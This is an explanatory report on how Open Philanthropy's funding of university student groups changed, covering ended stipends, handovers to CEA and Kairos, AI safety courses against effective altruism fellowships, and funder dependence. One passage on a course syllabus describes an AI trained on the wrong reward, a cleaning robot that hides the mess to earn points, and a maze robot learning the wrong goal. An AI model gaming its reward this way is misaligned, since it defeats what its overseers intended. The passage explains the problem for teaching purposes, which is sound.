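### The changes of December 2024

The team announced two changes on December 10, 2024, in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024). From the new year, effective altruism groups would have to apply to CEA for both expenses and any pay. AI safety groups could still apply to Open Philanthropy, but undergraduates organizing any kind of group could no longer get stipends. Full-time, non-student organizers could still get funding for work with groups outside effective altruism.

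Rose gave mostly practical reasons for handing support for effective altruism groups to CEA. The team was making grants in more areas than in 2022, and university groups took a lot of energy to support well. CEA already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them, so it knew much more about what was happening on campuses. Rose wrote that Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program but wasn't set up to be an excellent one. The move also fitted Good Ventures' wish to concentrate on fewer strategies, though Good Ventures was not withdrawing from effective altruism student groups.

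CEA had given up this work in 2022 partly because it had too many other things to do and thought Open Philanthropy was better at funding. Two and a half years later, Open Philanthropy was also too busy with other work, and it thought CEA was better at supporting groups. Bergal and Zabel had said from the start that their team would provide money but no mentoring or retreats, and Zabel had worried that the team had less staff time for the work than CEA.

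Ending undergraduate stipends was a harder decision. In the team's surveys, funded organizers said on average that stipends had made them more motivated and effective and led them to spend more hours organizing. A few could not have organized without the money. Rose called the effect substantive but not enormous. However, organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of such a reaction. The organizers' own attitudes were mixed.

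Rose also observed that student groups in other fields rarely paid undergraduates for part-time organizing. Organizers already had to defend unconventional ideas, and Rose thought it would be nice if they didn't have to defend their pay as well. The benefits of food and retreats seemed to compare better with their drawbacks, so the team kept paying for them.

People who receive a stipend have an obvious reason to say in a survey that it helps, and Rose gave no figures for the extra hours. The surveys also covered only organizers, so they could easily miss students who heard about the stipends and never came to a meeting.

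The original announcement ended stipends for graduate students too. On January 21, 2025, Rose called this an oversight and said the team would still pay graduate students to organize groups outside effective altruism. Paying them was less unusual, and their time was on average worth more.

### Should a funder care how stipends look?

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone thought the decision was a mistake. He argued that if stipends were cost-effective, dropping them to appear frugal would waste money, because the funder would have to spend more elsewhere to achieve the same good. Organizers would also have more trouble explaining themselves. Before, they could have said they were paid because it was cost-effective, but now they would have to say that their club's principles favored paying them and that their funder had made an exception because people found it strange. He thought people respected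 consistent principles, and expected the decision to do the movement's reputation more harm than good in the long run.

Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular. Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed that ending stipends did less good overall, and it evidently believed the opposite after counting the effects on reputation. Another reader, David T, doubted that stipends were cost-effective even without those effects. A paid organizer may not do enough extra work to justify the cost. And an organizer's main job is to persuade other students to be more altruistic, which is harder while being unusually well paid for work that most student societies leave to volunteers.

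Whether a stipend is worth paying depends on numbers that nobody in the discussion had, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group with a volunteer organizer attracts ten committed members a year, and would attract 15 if the organizer received $7,000. The stipend adds five members, at $1,400 each. If the payment also puts off three students who would otherwise have joined, it adds only two, at $3,500 each. A funder that thinks a committed member is worth $2,000 should pay the stipend in the first case but not in the second. Asking the organizer whether the money helped won't show which case applies.

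Habryka admitted he was inferring that the stipends were cost-effective. Open Philanthropy's staff had previously told him that university group funding beat most of their other grants by a wide margin, and he had seen no sign that they had changed their minds. But their judgment was about group funding in general, and it could be true even if most of the benefit came from the retreats and the food rather than the stipends.

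He also objected that Stein-Perlman's reasoning could justify a movement in misdescribing its own principles whenever doing so led people to act better. The students whose disapproval worried the funder were the people an effective altruism club was trying to teach about cost-effectiveness. He thought the club would start its relationship with them badly if it told them that it would have paid its organizers but expected students not to understand.

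This is a real difficulty for an organizer who has to explain the policy, but students may understand the stipends and still dislike them. A student who understands cost-effectiveness may still wonder whether the president of a club about altruism, who earns $25 an hour, would be there without the money. Zabel had the same worry in 2022, when she wrote that generous funding could attract people who didn't share the team's goals.

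Rose's decision departed from Zabel's general preference for explaining unusual choices instead of avoiding them. It also applied to AI safety groups, whose stipends she had expected to look less odd. But she had described higher pay as an experiment for a few years, and the team ended it after about two and a half, with mixed survey results.

### Students who cannot afford to volunteer

Several readers worried more about who could organize groups without pay. Jason, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, pointed out that running a group was a common way to gain experience for jobs in the movement. If only students with family money could afford to organize, they would have an unfair advantage, and employers might miss better candidates. He proposed keeping stipends for students with financial need and capping the amount at what students at the same university usually earned. The university's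 financial aid decisions could serve as a rough test of need.

The same worry came up when Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) described what it would offer after the handover. Weronika Zurek, the only organizer of a university group, wrote that a grant from Open Philanthropy had been the most important thing in getting the group started. Zurek was not in financial difficulty but had expected to need a job at some point, and did not think it possible to work while studying and running the group.

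Another commenter guessed that few recipients had needed the money and that most had just wanted an incentive. A third replied that need was more common than this suggested, citing a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, for an average of 14.5 hours a week. Three-quarters of those with jobs said they worked to meet their living costs. Many fellows spent about that many hours a week on their groups, so a student with an ordinary job would have had to find as much time again for organizing.

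A stipend limited to students in need would have cost less than one for everybody and been easier to defend on campus. Rose did not discuss this option. The readers' examples show that some groups depended on stipends, but they don't show how many did.

### What effective altruism groups got from CEA

CEA did not replace the stipends. It said it recognized Open Philanthropy's concerns and lacked the staff to set up a system for paying part-time organizers. It also said it would look into the question and hoped to publish more by the following summer. Joris Pijpers, who led CEA's university groups team, told Zurek that this work would consider students who could not organize without pay. CEA had taken over funding for full-time organizers in summer 2024, when there were only two.

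In late 2023, CEA had already stopped guaranteeing stipends to organizers of new groups because it thought the money could achieve more elsewhere, it explained in an October 2024 review of its work. Effective altruism groups were therefore moving to a funder that had made a similar decision a year earlier, for a different reason.

CEA made small expense grants, giving 52 groups a total of $122,077 between August 2023 and June 2024, or about $2,350 each. Open Philanthropy was also paying many groups' expenses during that time, and it let them spend more flexibly than CEA, which set amounts for particular items. CEA expected to make more grants after the handover, but it paused payments in June and July 2025 and resumed them on August 11. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants are back* (2025) lists snacks, books and room bookings as the most common expenses and encourages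 more groups to apply.

CEA offered these groups a good deal of support besides money. In 2024, 189 organizers from 34 countries took part in its Organizer Support Program, which begins with three weeks of mentoring before the semester. A well-mentored volunteer may run a better group than a paid student with no one to ask for advice, though CEA has not published a comparison.

### How AI safety groups came to Kairos

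Kairos also began inside CEA. When organizers of AI safety groups asked for help, CEA first added them to its existing mentoring program. In February 2024 it hired Agustín Covarrubias to build something more specialized, and that April it advertised for a co-founder in *CEA seeks co-founder for AI safety group support spin-off*. There, CEA gave two reasons for making the project independent: AI safety groups had mostly copied effective altruism groups, and not all of what they copied was working; and a separate organization could appeal to organizers with no connection to effective altruism.

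Covarrubias and Neav Topaz left CEA in August 2024 to found Kairos. They took the mentoring program for AI safety groups with them and accepted 35 organizers from 31 groups in their first independent round. Kairos also took over SPAR, a part-time online program in which people early in their careers spend three months on a project with an experienced AI safety researcher.

When Open Philanthropy gave up funding effective altruism groups that December, it had no obvious candidate to take over funding AI safety groups. By July 2025 it thought Kairos was ready, and on July 22 it announced that it was closing its university program and transferring the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said organizers had benefited from more active support, which Kairos could provide better.

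Kairos combined the money and the mentoring in a new program, the Pathfinder Fellowship. As *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes it, each group starts with $500. Its organizers then draw up a budget with a mentor's help, and Kairos uses the budget to decide on longer-term funding. Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply for money alone at any time of year. As before, only some graduate students can receive stipends, and Kairos promised to keep funding standards and amounts roughly the same.

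The way students receive the money also changed. Open Philanthropy had sent grants to individuals, who had to track the spending and might have to deal with the tax. Under Pathfinder, a group without its own legal entity gets a payment card with a spending limit through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

The transfer left out some groups the fellowship was meant to encourage. In December 2024 Saul Munn, a reader, asked what would happen to forecasting, biosecurity and rationality clubs. These clubs could still apply to Open Philanthropy for another seven months. But Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* now directs effective altruism groups to CEA, AI safety groups to Kairos, and organizations with full-time staff to a general application form. It doesn't mention student clubs on other subjects, and Pathfinder is only for AI safety and policy.

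### Kairos's results in 2026

Pathfinder grew from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). SPAR grew about fivefold after Kairos took it over, and received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 by the time it announced Coefficient Giving's $50 million commitment later that year. It hoped to have 18 by the end of December.

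Kairos also tried to find out how many of its past participants now had full-time jobs in AI safety. It had an AI agent search for them using the records of all its past programs, then checked each result by hand. It found about 80, counting only people at organizations it considered truly committed to AI safety.

Unlike the Capacity Building team's career surveys, this count started with everyone who had taken part, including those who went on to do something else. But Kairos did not publish the total number of participants, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. It also did not say how many of the 80 people came through student groups and how many through SPAR, which chooses its participants from a large pool of people already interested in research.

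Kairos called the count conservative. Checking by hand would remove people the agent had included by mistake, but wouldn't recover anyone it had missed, so the true number could well be higher. It is harder to tell how many of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway. Kairos believed its programs were the main reason a large fraction of them did, because it often reached people early, many had been in no other AI safety program, and it surveyed participants before and after. The surveys could be good evidence, but Kairos did not report their results. Someone who had been in no other program might still have joined one if Kairos had rejected them.

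Its other main finding was that people were having an impact sooner. When Kairos began, it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to do so, and it considered moving away from early-career people in case powerful AI arrived first. It now estimates five to nine months. It thinks the main reason is a greater sense of urgency, and reports that more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

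The estimate applies to roughly the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, so it isn't a forecast for a typical student organizer. It may also be too low, because the program is so young that some slower career changes won't have happened yet. If half of a group start useful work after six months and the other half after two years, someone who checks after one year will see only the first half and conclude that it takes six months. Still, Kairos says it sees many more fast career changes than when it started, which this bias doesn't easily explain.

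Kairos used the finding to justify investing more in university groups. It planned to help start new groups at top universities, let organizers spend time with other groups, and fund regional organizers who would each serve several campuses. This would make some organizing paid work again, but for people who helped many groups rather than for undergraduates who ran their own.

### What did CEA and Kairos each receive?

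The published grants don't show a payment to either organization specifically for taking over student groups. They do show the following amounts for CEA's Groups team and for Kairos:

| Year | CEA's Groups team | Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $986,169, in two grants | not yet founded |
| 2024 | $322,536 | $886,285 |
| 2025 | none listed | $195,000 |
| 2026 | no figure | $50 million commitment over two years |

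CEA's 2024 grant dates from September, three months before the handover, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)* (2024). That grant is the latest in Open Philanthropy's list of grants to CEA. Kairos received its first two grants before it took over the AI safety groups. Good Ventures describes the larger one as support for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring for those groups.

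Effective altruism groups may have received money even where the entries for CEA are blank. CEA could pay for them from its general support, which came to $23.2 million in 2024, and the funder may have been slow to publish later grants or published them elsewhere. CEA's Groups team also works with city and national groups, so the grants in the table weren't only for students.

It is just as hard to tell how much of Kairos's $50 million is for student groups, since the money also covers SPAR, workshops, a program for new organizations and much else. But the University Organizer Fellowship had spent only about $3 million a year on groups of every kind, including stipends. Kairos could spend that much on AI safety groups alone with an eighth of its new annual budget.

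## Did AI safety courses replace introductory effective altruism fellowships?

AI safety courses mostly did not replace introductory effective altruism fellowships. CEA's online courses and the student fellowships it supports had about 1,700 graduates in 2025, more than in 2024. But courses that begin with AI had overtaken them by then, and students who would once have joined an effective altruism fellowship could often choose an AI course instead.

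AI safety courses and introductory effective altruism fellowships are both free and last about eight weeks. In both, students do some reading and then discuss it in a small group. The organizers of AGI Safety Fundamentals took this format from the fellowships and changed the readings.

### Week by week

Students at an American college used the Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's *Introductory Fellowship* syllabus in fall 2021. The AI course in the table is the late-2022 version of the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which Richard Ngo compiled.

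| Week | Introductory fellowship | AGI Safety Fundamentals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Machine learning (optional) |
| 1 | Triage and the scale of suffering | Artificial general intelligence |
| 2 | Differences in impact | Goals and misalignment |
| 3 | Animals and the moral circle | How AI could cause a catastrophe |
| 4 | Longtermism | Learning from humans |
| 5 | Existential risk, including AI | Breaking up tasks for better supervision |
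| 6 | Criticisms of effective altruism | Interpretability |
| 7 | Comparing causes | Theory, governance and careers |
| 8 | Planning a career | Projects, four weeks later |

Students in the Swarthmore fellowship began with poverty and the idea that anyone with limited resources is already choosing whom to save. In an optional exercise in the second week, they estimated their lifetime income and worked out what a tenth of it could achieve at three charities recommended by GiveWell. They then voted on which charity would get $100 from the fellowship. In the third week, they wrote a letter to an imagined friend in the past who accepted slavery or some other wrong of the time.

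AI came up only briefly, in week 5. The required material for that week took about 70 minutes, including 25 for a chapter on pandemics and ten for an article on AI. That article was the only required item solely about AI in the first six weeks, which had about seven hours of required material. The optional lists had plenty more on AI.

The AI course spent 75 minutes on artificial general intelligence in its first week. One reading summarized a forecast that training AI systems to do highly impactful tasks would probably be feasible within four decades, though with great uncertainty.

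The second week covered two ways that training can go wrong. People may reward the wrong thing, as when a cleaning robot that earns points for a tidy-looking room learns to hide the mess. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. If the exit of every training maze is on the right, a robot may learn to go right instead of looking for the exit. Later weeks covered possible solutions, including interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network.

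After two weeks, the AI student could explain a technical problem that the Swarthmore student might never encounter. But the Swarthmore student had to think about why anyone should work on AI rather than malaria. None of the AI course's eight weeks was about that choice, though one discussion prompt was about how the prediction that AI will transform the world could turn out to be false.

The introductory course still opens in much the same way. In October 2026, CEA's online version, *Intro to effective altruism*, began with the "effectiveness mindset", followed by differences in impact and concern for animals. CEA advertised it with five questions, including one about preventing the next pandemic and one about how climate change compares with other risks, but none that mentioned AI.

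### From a reading group to BlueDot

AGI Safety Fundamentals grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, which in 2020 was the only regular activity there for people interested in AI safety. Newcomers couldn't follow the papers and soon left, while experienced members had to keep explaining the basics. That November Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, offered to write a structured introduction. Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge ran the course.

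Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tested the course in early 2021, partly so they could teach it themselves. For the second round, that summer, Erwan expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. EA Cambridge accepted 168 people, and about 120 of them attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

The course remained partly an effective altruist project after it got its own name. EA Cambridge advertised it through effective altruism groups, among other places, and helped local groups run their own versions. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was still offering both the technical and the governance curriculum to its groups. Groups could therefore add the AI course while keeping the older introductory fellowship. EA Warwick's *Reading Groups* page, for instance, lists an eight-week introductory fellowship and a seven-week AI safety course that the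 group hosts with the university's AI society.

BlueDot Impact was founded in 2022 to continue this work. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it added biosecurity and governance courses in 2023.

### The Harvard and MIT groups

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) began in spring 2022 as a group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students who read papers together. Before that, according to one of the career histories that Asya Bergal collected, seven to ten people had met weekly in a Harvard dining hall to talk about existential risk. In fall 2022, HAIST's organizers, including Xander Davies and Sam Marks, expanded it into two organizations, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA).

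Marks adapted AGI Safety Fundamentals for both universities. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, nearly as many as EA Cambridge had accepted worldwide a year earlier. About 60 were still attending by the end of the term. The organizers thought the most technical material came too late. Many participants liked the interpretability readings best, but these were in weeks 7 and 8, after much of the class had left.

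The organizers advertised in advanced mathematics and computer science classes, asked students to invite their friends, and presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also very important. They deliberately recruited differently from an effective altruism group, and this probably reached people who would have ignored an appeal to do good.

*AI safety university groups* (2022) reports that EA at Harvard wanted another organizer to work full-time on building the AI safety field, so it was not trying to keep HAIST out as a rival. Both groups could gain from the same student, at least if the effective altruism group cared more about what its members went on to do than about how many it had.

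In spring 2023, *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* by Makanaka Nyandoro reported that the team had 35 members and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. The smaller number doesn't necessarily mean interest had fallen, because the 130 participants in fall 2022 came from both universities. By 2026 MIT AI Alignment had more than 300 active members, and its eight-week course required no background in AI.

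### How many people took each kind of course?

No one has counted everyone who took either kind of course, but several organizations have published partial figures:

| Year | Introductory effective altruism courses | AI safety courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | no comparable figure | about 180 in AGI Safety Fundamentals |
| 2022 | almost 700 graduates at groups in one CEA program | 400 at BlueDot, 130 at Harvard and MIT |
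| 2023 | no comparable figure | 500 or 900 at BlueDot |
| 2024 | about 1,320 graduates | 2,600 or 3,500 at BlueDot |
| 2025 | about 1,700 graduates | no figure for the year |
| 2026 | no figure for the year | over 10,000 at BlueDot since it began |

The 2022 figure for effective altruism comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) *Retrospective* on its accelerator program for university groups. The figure excludes groups outside that program and CEA's own virtual courses, which 288 university students took in late 2021 and early 2022, according to the *CEA Groups Q4 '21 and Q1 '22 update*.

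The totals for 2024 and 2025 add up three figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*:

| Graduates | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CEA's online courses | 561 | 769 |
| Fellowships at groups in CEA's main support program | about 650 | about 700 |
| Fellowships at groups in a pilot program | 113 | 235 |

BlueDot says it "trained 900" people in 2023 and "trained 3,500" in 2024. These could be yearly figures or running totals, so some years have two possible values. The figures also include people who studied biosecurity. Even if the figures are running totals, BlueDot taught about twice as many people in 2024 as CEA counted in all three rows, although some of BlueDot's students may not have finished.

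AI courses were somewhat smaller than introductory effective altruism courses in 2022 but clearly larger in 2024. Most of that growth can't have come from students who switched. The groups that CEA supported had almost 700 fellowship graduates in 2022, about 760 in 2024 and about 935 in 2025. CEA didn't support all the same groups each year, so the fellowship could have shrunk at individual universities while CEA added new ones. But if AI courses had simply taken the fellowship's students, it would be hard to explain why both grew in 2025.

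The best sign of substitution comes from the Netherlands. Completions of the introductory fellowship at Dutch universities fell from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an EA Forum discussion, and organizers there said students were becoming more interested in AI safety. However, 2023 was the first full year after FTX collapsed, so some students may have avoided effective altruism without joining anything else. CEA's programs in general shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024.

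Some effective altruism groups shifted their own focus to AI safety. A student at another university wrote in 2023 that the local effective altruism club "basically felt like an AI safety club" and that most of its regular members wanted to start AI reading groups. A club like this is still counted as an effective altruism group, even if a newcomer who cares about poverty finds nobody there to discuss it with.

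The older fellowship has also come back in places. Yale's effective altruism group ran one online for incoming students in summer 2025 and started the year stronger than many other groups. A year later, Princeton's group had more than 130 sign-ups for its own version, according to Sarah Bluhm's *College students, you should run a virtual summer EA intro* (2026). Students at Harvard and MIT were trying the same thing, several years after AI safety groups had become established on both campuses. EA Netherlands reported that completions of its introductory course rose from 36 to 87 in 2025.

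### Did students or funders cause the growth?

Students wanted AI courses before there was much money for them. Lockdowns may have contributed to the 250 applications in summer 2021, since many people were looking for something to do online, but they can't explain the 230 applications at Harvard and MIT in fall 2022. ChatGPT can't explain those either, because it came out near the end of that term.

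Funders were meanwhile putting more money into effective altruism groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that 13 of the 17 universities it considered most important had a funded organizer in the 2021–22 school year, up from six the year before. Two-thirds of the Capacity Building team's 2022 grants also went to effective altruism. If funding alone determined which programs students joined, the introductory fellowship's lead over AI safety courses should have grown.

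However, some effective altruism funding also helped AI courses. EA Cambridge created the main curriculum, and in 2022 organizers could use an existing group's mailing list and contacts to recruit for the courses. *AI safety university groups* counted only 16 groups with substantial AI safety programs that year, compared with more than 80 effective altruism groups. By November, the number of groups with such AI safety programs had risen to about 30.

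Money also affected how many interested students a course could admit and keep. EA Cambridge accepted only as many people as it had facilitators for, and began paying facilitators about $1,000 each for the next round. At Harvard and MIT, more than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on the programs, and several worked nearly full-time. MAIA, which met in scattered classrooms, lost many more participants than HAIST, which had an office. MAIA's organizers thought the lack of an office was one reason, along with a later start and fewer groups of friends taking the course together.

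Funding became more important to BlueDot over time. Its courses are free but each extra student adds costs, so without donors it could not have taught thousands of people a year, however many applied. It reports raising $5 million in 2024, $25 million in 2025 and $71 million in total. Student-group funding moved to Kairos in 2025, too late to explain how AI courses overtook the older fellowship.

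### Did the fellowships steer students toward AI?

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023), a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group accused such groups of turning newcomers into AI safety advocates without teaching them to think the question through. The author describes flying to San Francisco for an EA Global conference and a retreat three months after getting involved. Almost everyone at the retreat said that AI safety was the most important cause. The author went home agreeing, but concluded several months later that this had been deference, not careful thought.

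As president, the author then treated others in a similar way. In the last session of an introductory fellowship, five participants said what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. The author encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

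The readings alone would not have produced this result if Columbia's syllabus resembled Swarthmore's, which gave far more time to poverty and animals than to AI. But organizers can change a group a great deal by choosing whom to encourage after the fellowship. Suppose 100 students finish and 40 of them favor AI as a cause. If the organizers invite those 40 to conferences, half might join the group. If they ignore the other 60, perhaps one in ten will join anyway. Then 20 of the group's 26 members, or 77%, favor AI. Next year's students will meet facilitators who mostly favor AI, even though the syllabus is the same.

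Several readers disputed the evidence. One said that two people out of five was hardly proof of groupthink. Another objected to the author's suspicion of students who chose AI safety without a background in AI, arguing that nobody expects students to study climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, whose group ran no introductory fellowships and paid nobody, recognized none of the problems and thought the title should have referred only to Columbia. Others noted that CEA tells facilitators in its guides to support discussion rather than persuade people.

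The guides are a weak defense against the complaint, which was about what enthusiastic and inexperienced facilitators do in practice. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, took the complaint more seriously and said her team had been worrying about the same things. The team's most common reason for refusing to support a group was that the organizers agreed with effective altruist ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. The team tested for this in interviews by raising counterarguments.

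She defended retreats because they give people time to consider changing their lives and show them others who have done so, though she admitted that their results varied a lot. A reader who had worked on intensive rationality workshops thought organizers should be careful for the same reason. People at such events are unusually open to new ideas, so the reader's workshops had taught ways of thinking and avoided arguing for any particular cause.

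The accounts in the discussion come from a handful of universities, so they can't show how common the problem was. But a second student described an almost identical experience and believed claiming to prioritize AI would have made it easier to get funding. MacAskill also thought the incentive existed. A group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than it can count people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

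### What is missing from the AI courses?

MacAskill's main suggestion was to give AI safety its own movement, because he feared it would otherwise end up "eating EA". A separate AI course solves the problem of hidden motives.

But it solves the problem by leaving out the comparison that the Columbia author wanted students to make more carefully. A student can finish the course understanding reward misspecification well without knowing how the case for AI safety compares with the case for preventing pandemics. One reader of the Columbia post worried that people with different priorities would talk even less if they were in separate groups. Another expected many AI safety people to keep coming to effective altruism conferences. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, when most of them had started in effective altruism, but it is less likely to hold for students who first hear of AI safety in a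 computer science class.

Not every technical course should have to justify its subject against all others. Medical schools, for example, don't make their students consider law. Leaving out this comparison matters more when organizers also hope to change students' careers, and when students won't discuss how to use their careers anywhere else.

Some courses are even narrower. The Harvard group, now the AI Safety Student Team, covers technical work but not governance in its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, so a student who would be better at policy than at research has to learn about policy elsewhere.

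Students who start with AI may not accept the argument that it is an existential risk. In 2022 an organizer at the University of Southern California combined AGI Safety Fundamentals with a more practical machine learning course. The students seemed to like the coding assignments best, and many still did not believe that AI threatened humanity's survival this century. The organizer planned to add more discussion of the risk.

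### BlueDot's courses in 2026

BlueDot Impact once started everyone on Ngo's curriculum, but as of 2026 it recommends taking AGI Strategy first and then choosing a more specialized course. The 30-hour Technical AI Safety course covers current safety techniques and gaps in the research, and is for machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy professionals who already know roughly how developers train language models. In a separate 30-hour project course, which replaces the optional project at the end of the old course, participants contribute directly to AI safety research. The biosecurity course requires no knowledge of biology, so newcomers can choose between AI and biosecurity.

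Student groups have also updated their readings. In the spring 2026 version of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), students look at recent trends in AI's abilities before misalignment, and do all the assigned work during the weekly meetings.

BlueDot began offering courses every month in 2025 and moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026. It also runs in-person programs and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects. Someone who finished AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 got a list of further resources and had to find a funder or an employer, whereas a 2026 graduate can apply to BlueDot itself for a grant.

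## How much power did one funder have over the community?

Open Philanthropy largely determined how big the effective altruism movement's main organizations could become. In late 2023 it funded about four-fifths of the general budgets of both CEA and 80,000 Hours. There is much less evidence that it told them what to do, although an organization with one large funder can often guess what the funder wants.

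### How dependent were the organizations?

The available figures don't all measure the same thing. Some compare Open Philanthropy's money with an organization's budget, and others with its income.

| Organization | Period | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | 2023 | 80% of the budget |
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | about 90% of income |
| 80,000 Hours | October 2023 to June 2024 | 80% of the general budget |
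| EA Funds' Infrastructure Fund | 2022 | about 84% of income |
| EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund | 2022 | 39% of income |
| BlueDot Impact | 2022 to 2026 | at least 39% of all money raised |

The 2022 figure for 80,000 Hours is an estimate, made by comparing two published grants from that year, totaling $4.25 million, with the $4.72 million of income in its *Financial accounts*. The later figure comes from *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (2023), in which Niel Bowerman and 80,000 Hours asked the public for $1.2 million to cover the last fifth of nine months of general spending. Open Philanthropy was also paying for marketing, which that budget left out, so its share of total spending was probably higher.

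No other donor gave nearly as much as Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations to the organization at about £45 million by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving and no more than £2 million from any other donor. The page lists donations from Coefficient Giving in every year from 2017 to 2026 except 2021. In 2021, 80,000 Hours took in $1.21 million and spent $3.41 million. It had reserves and may not have tried hard to raise more, but its income that year gives some idea of how little it would have raised without its main donor.

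Good Ventures lists a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot. Together with the 2022 and 2023 grants, that is about $28 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. The true share is higher because this sum leaves out a grant from August 2024. A grant's size doesn't show much about dependence unless the recipient's total funding is also known. For example, Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $3.4 million for two rounds of MATS, which could have been most of the program's income or a small part of it.

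CEA's interim head said in late 2023 that the Capacity Building team tried not to pay more than its "fair share" of the budgets of organizations like CEA, and that this share was 80% that year. CEA hoped to raise $3.6 million from new donors for 2024. Jason, an EA Forum commenter, calculated that the funder's share would be 80% if CEA raised all of this and 92% if it raised none. He thought the difference hardly mattered. In his view, more donors would start to make CEA independent only when the main funder's share fell to around half, because CEA could then survive in a smaller form without that funder.

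Another reader pointed out that $3.6 million could instead fund Charity Entrepreneurship and Probably Good (a career service that covers more causes than 80,000 Hours) for a full year, plus Giving What We Can for half a year. People who disliked Open Philanthropy's priorities therefore had better uses for their money than slightly reducing its share of CEA's funding. CEA's dependence seems to have continued into 2024. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, May 2024)* (2024) lists $23.2 million, equal to 72–82% of the budget CEA had expected for that year.

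### How the dependence grew

Open Philanthropy at first limited its share of funding. In 2017 it told 80,000 Hours that the next year's grant would be no larger than what 80,000 Hours raised from other donors, and at most $1.25 million. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant came to $510,000, about 31% of 80,000 Hours' income in 2018. A rule like this prevents a funder from dominating an organization, but it also lets the organization grow only as fast as its smaller donors allow. 80,000 Hours had nine full-time staff in 2018 and 31 in 2024.

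A large grant can also make other donors feel less needed. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected this to happen at CEA. It thought that if it gave $5 million over two years, about $3.1 million would increase CEA's budgets. The other $1.9 million would partly go into reserves and partly replace money that CEA no longer raised elsewhere.

FTX's Future Fund was briefly a rival to Open Philanthropy. By one count, Open Philanthropy's longtermist program provided 66% of the money for building the movement in 2021 but only 44% in 2022, when the Future Fund provided 30%. Open Philanthropy then gained much of its influence because FTX, the only comparable donor, collapsed. After the collapse, William MacAskill put Open Philanthropy's share at around 70%.

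Even groups that never dealt with Open Philanthropy depended on it. In mid-2023 a former organizer complained that CEA had withdrawn money for a paid position at EA Berlin earlier that year, leaving the top candidates without funding. CEA replied that it had never promised the money and that the FTX collapse had forced it to choose between positions. The volunteer group had relied on CEA, which relied on Open Philanthropy. The former organizer concluded that local groups should look for more than one source of money.

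### Influence without instructions

CEA's interim head knew of no case in which Open Philanthropy had asked CEA to stop an activity because it had too little to do with catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and CEA would not carry them out unless someone else paid.

Even general support gives a funder influence, because the recipient needs it renewed. In late 2023 CEA had enough money to last until June 2024. Its interim head was about 80% confident that the Capacity Building team would renew its support at a similar level, but found it hard to predict what the team would want to fund. The grant that followed is dated May 2024. An organization in that position has good reason to avoid plans its funder might dislike, even if the funder has never complained.

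A funder's influence on a new organization begins before the organization has established habits or other donors to balance it. Kairos received its first large grant in the year it was founded. It now plans to open an incubator for new AI safety projects in early 2027 and is testing a shared database that other organizations can search for job candidates. Coefficient Giving's commitment to Kairos may therefore also affect which organizations start next and whom they hire.

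Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving, and the Capacity Building team in particular, for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. This is the clearest acknowledgment of strategic influence by any of the team's grantees. Kairos also gave its own reasons for the plans, such as faster career changes and a shortage of people who can run projects, so the acknowledgment isn't evidence that it gave in to pressure. A funder who sees much of the field can give valuable advice, but that advice is harder to turn down than advice from someone who isn't providing money.

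Open Philanthropy's staff also helped govern Effective Ventures, the legal home of CEA, 80,000 Hours and EA Funds. Claire Zabel became a trustee of its British charity in 2019, the year she took over the program, and Eli Rose joined the American board in 2023. The charity record containing Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2025 lists Rose as one of the British charity's three trustees. Trustees have a legal duty to the charity they serve, and by then this charity was much less important, since its yearly income had fallen from £141 million in 2022 to £12 million and 80,000 Hours had left. In earlier years, though, the person who recommended the largest grants also helped oversee the organizations that received them.

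A funder's influence is hardest to trace when grantees act on their guesses about what it wants. The person running the EA Forum for CEA said nobody at Open Philanthropy had ever required the site to produce as many career changes as possible, but funding proposals included figures on career changes because they helped make the case. Charities normally adapt proposals to their readers. Zachary Robinson described an effect on the work itself when he said it would feel wrong to spend the team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare.

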